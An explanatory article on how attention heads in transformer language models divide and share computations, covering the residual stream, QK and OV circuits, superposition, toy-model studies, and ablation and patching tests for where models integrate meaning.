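# Distributed attention heads and semantic integration in transformer language models

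## What multi-head attention computes, and what the two claims say

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each word separately. Each attention layer contains several smaller units, called attention heads, that run in parallel. Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to explain a trained network's output by how its parts work. Its researchers have often examined a model one head at a time, looking for heads with a recognizable function.

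Two claims bear on how far that approach can go. The distribution claim is that models spread single computations over several heads and use single heads for several computations, so the head is often the wrong unit to study. Models also somehow combine the meanings of words into the meaning of a phrase or sentence. The integration claim, made by many researchers, is that "high-level" activations, often those of the later layers, are responsible for this step. An activation is any vector of numbers that the model computes between input and output. Testing either claim requires some knowledge of what a head adds to the model and where it adds it.

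### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector in a learned table, and this vector starts a running total at that token's position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back in. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions:

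$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attn}^{l}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream entering layer $l$ is $x^l$, which has one row for each token. After the last layer, the model turns the final row into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

A component is said to "read" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and to "write" when it adds a vector to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer writes unless a later layer cancels it by writing the negative. The two equations leave out normalization, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. Most analyses ignore this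 step because neighbouring weights can absorb everything in it except the rescaling.

### One head, and the sum over heads

For each position $i$, an attention head multiplies the row $x_i$ by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and dividing by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the result back to the width of the residual stream.

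Suppose a head at the word "good", in "was not good", gives scores of 0 to "was", 2 to "not" and 0 to "good" itself. The softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 9.39. The resulting weights are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. Most of what the head writes at "good" therefore comes from "not", and researchers say the head "attends" from "good" to "not".

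For all positions at once, the computation reads:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad h(x) = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O$$

The mask $M$ blocks attention to later tokens. Each head works in a small slice of the stream. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer for the small research model Pythia-160M and 32 heads of 128 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B, which gives streams of 768 and 4,096 dimensions.

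Textbooks usually present the next step in a form that hides its simplicity. In the version that Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, reproduce, the layer lays the heads' results side by side in one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix, as if the matrix mixed the heads together. Elhage and colleagues show that it does not. Write $r^h$ for the weighted sum of values in head $h$, and cut the large matrix into one block of rows per head. Then

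$$\left[r^{1}, r^{2}, \ldots, r^{H}\right]\begin{bmatrix}W_O^{1}\\ W_O^{2}\\ \vdots\\ W_O^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^{h}W_O^{h}$$

The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Heads in the same layer compute without access to each other's results, and later parts of the model receive only this sum. If one head writes 0.6 along some direction and another writes 0.5, the rest of the model behaves exactly as it would if the first had written 1.1 and the second nothing. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences whose correct computation is known in advance. It concludes that the task fixes the heads' combined contribution but leaves much freedom in how they divide it.

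In newer models that use grouped-query attention, several query heads may share the same key and value matrices, as *Weight Patching* (2026) notes. This makes the heads' weights less independent, but each head still adds its own term to the sum.

### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices of a head always act in pairs. The score between two positions depends only on the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, and what the head moves depends only on $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$:

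$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The first product is the QK circuit, which determines which positions attend to which. The second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and where in the residual stream the copy goes. For example, if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "Harry", the QK circuit of an induction head makes it attend to "Potter", the token that followed the earlier "Harry", and the OV circuit raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes both circuits as maps between features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, usually as directions in activation space.

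Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run the model again with those patterns frozen. In the attention-only models they study, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from the choice of where to attend.

The split also limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head attends back to "keep", and its OV circuit receives "keep" but no information about which word attended to it. The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A second head could correct this error.

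### Distributed, polysemantic, redundant, superposed

Suppose a direction in the residual stream represents some property of the text, and a neuron in a later feed-forward layer activates when the value along that direction exceeds 1. One head adds 0.6 along the direction and another adds 0.5. Together they bring the value to 1.1, which activates the neuron. Either head alone would leave the value below 1 and the neuron inactive.

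This computation is distributed, meaning that several heads, in one layer or in several, carry it out jointly. The two heads in the example may do nothing else, so distribution does not require heads to have more than one function. Neither head can substitute for the other.

A polysemantic head performs several unrelated functions. Suppose a head writes 1.1 along one direction in response to a negation and 1.1 along a quite different direction in response to an open bracket, and no other head helps with either task. That head is polysemantic, but neither of its functions is distributed across heads. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a real example, L12H0, which promotes the next item in a series and also promotes acronyms of words in the context. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model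 that is the field's standard test model, perform at least two tasks. That estimate depends on a judgement about when two features count as related, and the paper acknowledges that it may have missed some single-purpose heads.

Redundancy means that several heads can each do the same job alone. If two heads both write 1.1 along the direction, the total is 2.2, and either one would have been enough. Kadem and Zheng explain how this can mislead anyone who studies heads one at a time. Removing either head has little effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both has a large effect.

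In trained models the spare head may also contribute little until the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. A backup head in layer 10 contributes +0.07 toward the right name while the main heads are intact, and +0.21 after their removal. A random comparison head stays near zero. The tendency of later components to make up for a missing one is called self-repair. Only downstream components can compensate in this way, because heads in the same layer never receive each other's output.

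Attention superposition is the more specific hypothesis that a layer fits in more attention units than it has heads by spreading the units over shared heads. An attention unit is a single interpretable operation of attention, defined by which positions interact and what moves between them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed the hypothesis by analogy with neurons, and He and colleagues draw out two implications: one unit extends over several heads, and one head contains parts of several units. Superposition therefore always involves distribution and polysemanticity, but both can occur without it. For example, if two heads each carry half of two units, the units are distributed and the heads are polysemantic, but there are no more units than heads, and an analyst could in principle recombine the heads so that each unit has its own. Redundancy is separate from superposition,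 because three units squeezed into two heads leave no spare copy of any unit.

Researchers are still studying how common superposition is in trained models. He et al. report that about a quarter of the units they extracted extend over several heads, while induction mostly happens in single heads. Jermyn, Lindsey et al. report "significant evidence" for superposition in *Progress on Attention*, preliminary notes from Anthropic. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weight matrices rather than activations, finds that most query and key components have some weight in every head, and calls this weak evidence for superposition.

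*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* lists several possible explanations for a head whose attention pattern makes no sense to a human: the head may be polysemantic, it may be one part of a distributed circuit, or the analyst may have divided the model into the wrong units. Inspecting the pattern alone will not show which explanation is correct.

### "High-level" activations and semantic integration

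Writers on language models call an activation "high-level" either because it occurs late in the network (the depth sense) or because it encodes something abstract, such as the topic or mood of a passage, rather than the identity of a word (the content sense). The evidence indicates that models don't simply grow more abstract from the first layer to the last, so the two senses don't always coincide.

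Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the most abstract features in an eight-layer model seemed to be in layers 4 to 6, including features for progressive political messages and descriptions of interpersonal conflict. Features in the final layer fired in simple situations, often on single tokens, and predicted plausible next tokens. These are impressions, since the team did not survey the features carefully and favored ones relevant to safety. They agree, though, with a more systematic study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), in which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested for over 100 features in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found the neurons for contextual features, such as whether a text is Python code, mainly in the middle layers. A late layer has to prepare the next token, so much of its content may relate to that task. Finding abstract content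 in a middle layer therefore supports the integration claim in the content sense but counts against it in the depth sense.

Semantic integration combines word meanings and context into a meaning that the separate words do not carry. Suppose, for example, that "good" counts as +1, "bad" counts as −1, and "not" adds a fixed amount $c$. Then "not good" is negative only if $c$ is below −1, and "not bad" is positive only if $c$ is above +1, so no value of $c$ works for both. A model that handles both phrases must make the effect of "not" depend on the neighbouring word, which a sum of separate word contributions cannot do. If the attention weights are fixed, attention computes such a sum from the word vectors it receives, so the dependence must come from weights that change with the input or from the feed-forward layers.

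Other cases require more of the sentence and some knowledge of the world. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, pairs "horror movie was haunting" with "romantic comedy was haunting". "Haunting" is praise in the first phrase and a complaint in the second.

### Probes, ablations and patches

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To find out whether layer 5 represents verb tense, a researcher collects layer 5's activations for many verbs, labels each verb with its tense, and trains a classifier on part of the data. If the classifier predicts tense well on the rest, layer 5 contains information about tense, but the model may not use it. In the threshold example, a probe could detect the property from the first head's output alone, since 0.6 differs from 0, even though 0.6 alone doesn't change the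 neuron's output.

An ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measures the change in the model's behaviour. The average is the gentler choice, because a zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching also replaces an activation, but takes the replacement from a run of the same model on a different input. Zhang and colleagues treat both as one operation. For an internal activation $o$, a replacement $\tilde{o}$ and an output of interest $F$, such as the probability of a certain word, the causal effect is

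$$\Delta F(o) = F(o \leftarrow \tilde{o}) - F(o)$$

with everything else left to run as usual.

The result of a patch depends on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes "noising", which puts an activation from a changed input into a normal run, from "denoising", which puts a normal activation into a run on the changed input. When two components are both necessary, like the heads that write 0.6 and 0.5, noising either one breaks the result, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. When either component is enough alone, noising one leaves the result intact, while denoising one restores it.

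### What each claim predicts

These tools give different results for different arrangements of heads in the threshold example. In the table, "on" means that the later neuron still fires.

| Arrangement | Heads write | Any one head removed | All removed | Only one head present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 1.1 | off | off | on |
| Distributed, nothing to spare | 0.6 + 0.5 | off | off | off |
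| Distributed, with a margin | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 | on | off | off |
| Redundant | 1.1 + 1.1 | on | off | on |

A weak effect from removing a single head is poor evidence of distributed computation, although people sometimes treat it as the defining sign. The table shows that removing one head from a distributed group turns the behaviour off if the heads together contribute only just enough to produce it, and has no effect if they contribute more than enough. Removing one head also has no effect when the heads are redundant. The distribution claim predicts that removing the whole group destroys the behaviour and that no head can sustain it alone. Real outputs are graded, so experimenters should expect partial effects where the table has "on" and "off". Self-repair can also make removing any single head look less damaging than it is.

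Group removal needs a control as well, since a model that loses enough heads will fail at any task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) provides one for induction. Ablating the five clearest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from induction, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the whole "community" of heads that the map assigns to induction removed 97.1%, while ablating an equally large set of the remaining heads removed 2.9%. This is the expected pattern, but the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating another control set, which shared 222 heads with the community, removed 90.5%, so the experiment doesn't show which of the 443 heads the model needs.

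*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads that cause a target impairment when removed together. In 50 sets of two or more heads, no head caused that impairment when removed alone. This is partly because the procedure pruned most sets until sparing one more head would undo the impairment.

For the integration claim, a useful test compares two sentences of equal length, such as "the film was really good" and "the film was not good". The last word is the same in both, so any difference between its activations must come from the context. The test copies the activation at "good" from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and records whether the model's judgment of the film changes. If integration happens late, and at that word, patches in the early and middle layers should not change the judgment, and patches from some late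 layer onward should reverse it. Running the same test at later tokens checks whether the model combines "not" and "good" there instead. The test also needs to be repeated with "bad" in place of "good", where the patch should make the judgment more positive. If it doesn't, the activation may encode only that "not" occurred.

The layer where the effect begins is more informative than the layer where it is largest, because a patch close to the output replaces nearly everything the answer depends on. Such a patch will have a large effect no matter where the combining took place.

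Results already conflict because studies lack a shared test. Hatua patched GPT-2 layer by layer and concluded that it integrates context mainly in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0), although some phenomena, including double negation, peaked in the first three layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) patched heads in the same model and placed negation in layers 4 to 6. Hatua measured the effect on a sentiment probe that reads the final layer, while the negation study used its own score for sensitivity to "not", so the two may have located different steps of the same process.

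## Why a model would spread one computation over several heads: theory and toy models

The design of a transformer does not assign any computation to a particular head. Sometimes heads can divide a computation in many ways without changing the layer's behaviour, and sometimes a single head cannot do the computation at all. Researchers study both cases with toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data, usually with a correct solution known in advance.

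### When the layer does not fix the split

Suppose two heads always have the same attention pattern $A$, and write $W_1$ and $W_2$ for their OV circuits. Their joint output is

$$A x W_1 + A x W_2 = A x (W_1 + W_2)$$

Only the sum $M = W_1 + W_2$ affects the rest of the model. The first head could supply 30% of $M$ and the second 70%, or the first could supply $M + N$ and the second $-N$ for some other matrix $N$. The layer's output would be the same in both cases.

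Rank limits this freedom. A head of 64 dimensions passes everything it copies through a 64-dimensional value vector, so its OV circuit has a rank of at most 64, and two such heads can produce an $M$ of rank at most 128. If the rank of $M$ is 64 or less, one head can produce it alone. If the rank is 128, each head must supply 64 dimensions, but $M$ does not determine which ones. If $M = BC$, where $B$ has 128 columns and $C$ has 128 rows, one head can take the first 64 columns of $B$ and the first 64 rows of $C$, and the other head can take the rest. For any invertible matrix $G$, the product $(BG)(G^{-1}C)$ is still $M$, and the same split now gives two different heads with the same joint output.

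Heads with different attention patterns have less freedom to exchange parts of their OV circuits without changing the output. Moving a piece $N$ from the second head's OV circuit to the first changes the output by $(A_1 - A_2)\,xN$. If the first head puts 0.9 of its attention on "not", the second puts 0.1 there, and $N$ copies a value of 1 from "not", the move changes the output by 0.8. Some freedom remains if the patterns are linearly dependent. If $\sum_h c_h A_h = 0$ on every input, adding $c_h N$ to each head's OV circuit leaves the output unchanged. For example, if a third head's pattern is always the average of two others, half of its OV circuit can be added to each of theirs and its own set to zero, as long as the new circuits stay within each head's rank limit.

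The layer's behaviour therefore doesn't determine a unique answer, and an analyst who wants one has to add a preference, such as for simplicity or sparsity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this with parameter decomposition, which it applies to the weights of all heads together, without treating the boundaries between heads as special.

### The skip-trigram model and its correction

A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if token A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C". "Keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are skip-trigrams with the same first word, and a single head cannot distinguish them. Anthropic's interpretability team calls such a group "OV-incoherent".

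For its May 2023 toy model, Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When the data contained more of these skip-trigrams than the layer had heads, the transformer spread each one across at least two heads. The team interpreted this as attention superposition and warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

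Two months later the team worked out what a simpler model with two heads was doing. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), two heads can handle a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams without any error. Take the rules [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5]. A promoting head attends from the current token to itself and raises the score of the token that would complete the rule, whether or not [0] occurred. A cancelling head attends to [0] if it is present and then writes nothing. If [0] is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the promoting head's output. With a score of 10 for illustration:

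| Was there an earlier [0]? | Current token | Promoting head | Cancelling head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | [1] | +10 for [4] | 0 | +10 for [4] |
| no | [1] | +10 for [4] | −10 for [4] | 0 |
| yes | [2] | +10 for [5] | 0 | +10 for [5] |
| no | [2] | +10 for [5] | −10 for [5] | 0 |

In a 12-token vocabulary where every token except [4] has a score of 0, a score of 10 gives [4] a probability of 99.95%. If [4] also has a score of 0, its probability is 1/12, the same as every other token's.

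The computation is distributed because it needs both heads. Without the cancelling head, the model would predict [4] after every [1], and without the promoting head it would lose the rule altogether. But adding a third rule, [0] … [3] → [6], requires only one more entry in each OV circuit, not a third head. The team had counted each skip-trigram as a unit, which gave the layer more units than heads. If the units are instead "promote" and "cancel unless [0] occurred", there are two units in two heads. The team was no longer certain that superposition was the right description.

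Trained models also don't divide the work as neatly as in the table. The July note reports that each head takes a subset of the skip-trigrams. The table suggests how this could happen. If the two heads swap roles when the current token is [2], but not when it is [1], every sum stays the same, but one head now promotes [4] and cancels [5] while the other does the reverse. Neither head makes much sense alone, although the layer still carries out a two-part computation that can be described in one sentence.

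A gated attention block is a replacement layer meant to undo this kind of mixing. It has twice as many heads as the original layer and is trained to reproduce that layer's output. Each head also has a gate for every pair of positions, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention weight for that pair. The training penalty is larger for two half-open gates than for one fully open gate, which favours solutions where a single head handles each pair. One four-head model had learned five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, four of them in single heads and the fifth across all four heads. The eight-head gated block gave each skip-trigram its own head, and the correct completion still ranked first when any combination of the other heads was removed.

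However, the penalty rewards this outcome, and the July algorithm needs only two heads for the same five rules. The gated block therefore shows that the original layer can be described with one head per skip-trigram, but not that it worked that way. Anthropic's researchers, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also found heads for specific skip-trigrams in a learned replacement layer, but they described the results as messy and suspected that the training was poorly optimized.

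### Two heads with opposite priorities

A reply to Anthropic's model used a task in which the current token is always the same and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from [1] to [4], some noise tokens, and a final [0], where the model must identify the pair of signals. There are ten possible pairs, since order doesn't matter and a signal may occur twice. A one-layer model with two five-dimensional heads perfectly solved this task, which the reply called "OV-coherent".

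In the trained model, each head attends almost entirely to whichever signal in the sequence ranks highest in its own fixed order. The first head's order is 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second's is 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the sequence contains [3] and [4]. The first head attends to [3]. It would have attended to [2] if [2] were present, so it can leave out the pair {2,3} and raise the scores of {1,3}, {3,3} and {3,4}. The second head attends to [4], which rules out [1], and raises the scores of {2,4}, {3,4} and {4,4}. {3,4} is the only pair that both heads raise. This scheme gives the right answer for all ten pairs, although the trained heads follow it only roughly.

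Critics of the model pointed out that one head would have been enough. The head could divide its attention equally between the two signals, with each signal adding 3 to the score of its own doubled pair and 2 to the score of every other pair that contains it. If the sequence contains [3] and [4], {3,4} receives an average of 2, {3,3} and {4,4} receive 1.5, and the other pairs receive 1 or nothing. If it contains [3] twice, {3,3} receives 3 and the next-highest pairs receive 2. This solution needs a head with at least four dimensions, and the trained heads had five.

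The critics also rightly objected to the word "superposition". The ten pairs should not be counted as ten separate units, just as a long list of skip-trigrams should not, and each head here does about half of one computation. The example shows that training can produce a distributed solution even when a single head would be enough. Dividing the computation is more useful when heads are narrower. Two heads with only one dimension each also solved the task, which one such head could not have done.

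### Five units in two heads

In January 2024 Anthropic built a model in which the number of attention units was known, because the researchers generated the units themselves. They made five, each with a sparse attention pattern $A_i$ and a sparse OV circuit $W_i$. The model had to use only two heads to reproduce the sum of the five units' outputs after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. It received the five true patterns and learned two mixing weights for each unit. These weights blended the five patterns into two, and also blended the five OV circuits.

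If $m_i$ is the pair of mixing weights for unit $i$, multiplying out the two heads gives

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i\, x\, W_j$$

The terms with $i = j$ are correct. The others are errors, because they combine one unit's pattern with another unit's OV circuit. Five directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so some errors are unavoidable. If the five pairs of weights are spaced evenly around a circle, the product $m_i \cdot m_j$ is 1 for a unit with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the two units farther away.

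Suppose unit 1 attends to a token from which $W_1$ reads a value of 1. If the other OV circuits read nothing from that token, the output is exactly right. If a neighbour's OV circuit also reads a 1 there, an unwanted 0.31 appears in that neighbour's part of the output. If a farther unit's OV circuit does so, the unwanted value is −0.81, which the ReLU removes if nothing else has written there. The arrangement works as long as such overlaps are rare. With dense OV circuits, every unit reads something from every token, so the errors are constant. This would explain why the team tended to see no superposition when the OV circuits were dense.

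The trained mixing weights formed a geometric arrangement resembling the regular shapes in *Toy Models of Superposition*, earlier work on networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Of Anthropic's toy models, this one is the best evidence for attention superposition in the strict sense, because five units share two heads. But it omits half of what a head does, which is computing the attention pattern from queries and keys. The model is given the correct patterns and can blend them with negative weights, whereas a real head cannot have negative attention. Multi-token transcoders, a later tool for extracting attention units from language models, reuse the toy model's form.

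### Computations that need both signs

Attention weights cannot be negative, and this constraint alone can force a model to split one computation across two heads. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. Their process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and at each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$.

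To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current state. The attention layer starts from the long-run average and adds a correction for each earlier token. The size of the correction from $n$ steps back is proportional to $\zeta^n$, where $\zeta = 1 - 3x$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. At $x = 0.15$, the factors for the first three steps back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. One head can produce these factors by attending less to more distant tokens, and the trained head's attention pattern closely matched this prediction.

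At $x = 0.5$ the process changes state at every step, so a token that indicates state 1 is evidence against state 1 one step later and weaker evidence for it two steps later. The factors for one, two and three steps are −0.5, +0.25 and −0.125. A single head can reverse the sign of everything it copies, but it cannot reverse only every second token. When $\zeta$ was negative, transformers with one head learned an incomplete representation of the hidden states and predicted worse. With a second head, the model learned the predicted solution, in which one head handled even distances, the other handled odd distances, and their OV circuits pointed in opposite directions.

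Opposite heads also appear with in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave a one-layer attention model a list of examples $(x_\ell, y_\ell)$ from a noisy linear relationship and had it predict $y$ for a new $x_q$. Each head learned to take a weighted average of the known $y$ values. Positive heads give more weight to examples whose $x_\ell$ matches $x_q$ well and add their average to the output, while negative heads give more weight to poor matches and subtract theirs.

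Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the question $x_q = 3$, and a matching strength of $\omega = 0.1$. The positive head's average is 3.15 and the negative head's is 2.85. Both are close to 3, the plain average of the two answers, which is useless because it ignores the question. Subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves 0.30, the part that depends on $x_q$. For small $\omega$ and $L$ examples, the difference is approximately

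$$\frac{2\omega}{L}\sum_{\ell}\left(x_\ell\cdot x_q - \overline{x\cdot x_q}\right) y_\ell$$

where the bar marks the average over the examples. Up to a scale that the OV weights set, this is the prediction after one step of gradient descent from a slope of zero, with a correction for the average. A single head cannot do the subtraction, and its prediction error is strictly higher.

In models with more than two heads, the heads form a positive group and a negative group. The matching strengths have nearly the same magnitude across heads, so heads within a group have nearly the same attention pattern. By the algebra above, the division of work among them is therefore close to arbitrary.

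The researchers also gave the model several regression tasks at once. When heads outnumbered tasks, the heads specialized by task. When there were more tasks than heads but fewer than twice as many, as with six tasks and four heads, single heads encoded several tasks, which the researchers call superposition. The same layer can therefore learn distributed or polysemantic heads, depending on how many heads it has relative to the number of tasks.

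### Why many small heads can hold more

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) examines the benefit of multiple heads through the QK circuit. In the basic task, each of $m$ tokens has exactly one partner and must attend to it whenever it is present. The limited resource is the total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the width of each head's keys, $d_k$. No token ever needs to attend to two partners at once, so that need can't explain any benefit from more heads.

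Adler's construction gives every token a random code of $d_k$ entries, each +1 or −1, and uses the partner's code as the query. With 64 entries, the right partner scores 64 and a wrong one typically scores around 8 in either direction. The difficulty begins when there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream. The token vectors then overlap, and each query picks up traces of other tokens' codes. The main part of this noise grows with $B$, the number of tokens that a head serves:

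$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

Here $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the stream. For the right partner to stand out, the noise must stay below a fixed fraction of $d_k$. If one head handles all $m$ tokens, it needs a key dimension of about $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$, ignoring constants. If $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads handle $d_{\text{model}}$ tokens each, their key dimensions total only about $(m/d_{\text{model}})\log m$. For 512 tokens in a stream of 64 dimensions, the single head needs about eight times the total key dimension of the many-headed arrangement. Adler proves that no arrangement can do much better than the many-headed one, but does not rule out a better single-head design.

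Training experiments roughly matched the theory. Across 64 to 512 tokens and streams of 16 to 64 dimensions, the smallest budget that reached 99% on the accuracy measure was about 1.19 times $m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$, and the fit explained 94% of the variation. The best number of heads rose roughly in line with $m/d_{\text{model}}$, and at the threshold the heads were only 5 to 24 dimensions wide. The basic model keeps the highest score from any head instead of applying a softmax, but the advantage of several heads persisted with a softmax, with a value pathway, and in a full transformer layer with GPT-2's token embeddings. The advantage shrank when tokens were less crowded. With 64 tokens in 32 dimensions and a value pathway, a single head was competitive, and with small budgets it sometimes beat sixteen very narrow heads.

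This is a good argument for having many heads and for expecting each to store many relations. It is a weaker argument for spreading one computation over several heads, because Adler's construction assigns each relation to exactly one head. Adler does suggest that repeating an important relation in several heads could reduce noise, which would be a reason for redundancy.

### Independent factors, shared heads

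The most direct test of whether separate computations happen in separate heads uses data made of independent parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small random processes, three of them Mess3, and merged their outputs at each step into a single token. The vocabulary had 432 such tokens and a start marker, and a token's number did not show that the token had parts.

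A model could track every combination of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions, or track the five factors separately, which takes 10. The trained four-layer transformers tracked the factors separately. About 10 dimensions came to account for 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas the joint solution would have needed 135. Each factor had its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others.

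*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) found, in tests on factored processes, that attention heads need not divide along the same lines as the factors. A head may specialize in one factor, several heads may compose to update one factor, or a head may contribute to several factors at once. Which of these happens depends on the number of heads available, the course of training, and the generator's spectrum, meaning the eigenvalues that set how the influence of past tokens fades.

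In the Mess3 arithmetic, two factors with the same positive eigenvalue need the same fading attention pattern, so one head can serve both by copying each factor into its own subspace. Factors with different positive eigenvalues need different patterns. Suppose one factor has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and another −0.5, and one head attends to odd distances and the other to even ones. Both heads write with a positive sign in the first factor's subspace, but the odd-distance head writes with a negative sign in the second's.

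| Steps back | Odd-distance head attends | Even-distance head attends | First factor receives | Second factor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

Each factor gets the sequence it requires. Both heads take part in both computations, although the two factors are unrelated and occupy separate subspaces. One head skips every second token and the other skips the rest, so someone who looked only at the attention patterns could reasonably conclude that the model tracks odd and even positions.

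Effective subspace attention is the study's tool for such cases. It is a single number that combines how strongly the heads attend with what their OV circuits do in one factor's subspace. In the simplified example, where a head's OV circuit multiplies factor $f$ by one number $g^h_f$, the quantity that matters for positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, g^h_f$$

and the last two columns of the table are its values. The sum stays the same when heads trade work without changing the output, which the individual patterns do not. In the trained transformers, the combined quantity recovered the computation that theory predicted even where single heads were illegible. The method does require knowing each factor's subspace. In artificial data the researcher can work it out from the generator, but for a language model someone would first have to find it.

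In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) model training on a simplified task to explain why many heads in practice learn much the same thing. At first no head specializes, and then different heads align with the hidden signals one after another. How many heads look specialized may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

### Coupled heads in a small trained network

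*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) provides a case in which the task was not designed to force heads to cooperate. The model has two attention layers of eight heads each and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It is given two labeled handwritten characters and must label a third, drawn from 12,800 classes whose labels stay fixed during training.

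By the end of training, the second layer's heads attend to the label that the third character's class always had and copy it to the output, regardless of which character it accompanies in the input. This amounts to one skip-trigram per class. When the researchers left only one second-layer head active at a time and set its attention by hand, the output followed the attention almost perfectly, so every head can do the copying. But no head attends perfectly to the right label, and their attention varies from one input to the next. Singh and colleagues suspect that the skip-trigrams are in superposition, because there are 12,800 of them and only eight heads.

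The July 2023 correction is a reason to be careful with that count. All the skip-trigrams share one copying operation, so the crowding must be in how characters are matched to labels. This is Adler's setting, with about 200 classes per dimension of the residual stream, where a shortage of capacity makes attention noisy even when each relation has its own head. Removing groups of heads for one class at a time would help distinguish noise from superposition.

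The evidence for coupling between the layers is stronger. Accuracy on the relevant test was 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. It fell to 59.3% when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's values, and to 57.5% when they removed its contribution to the keys. Earlier in training, the second-layer heads had worked as induction heads, using whatever labels the input supplied. Their weights barely changed afterwards, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, which gave the second layer a different function.

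These networks can't show how often language models spread computations over heads. Most of their tasks were built to make sharing necessary or easy to detect, and ordinary text may rarely favor sharing as strongly. The experiments do suggest looking in language models for heads with nearly identical attention patterns, pairs of heads with opposing OV circuits, and layers that have to distinguish far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

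## Watching individual heads: attention patterns and head outputs

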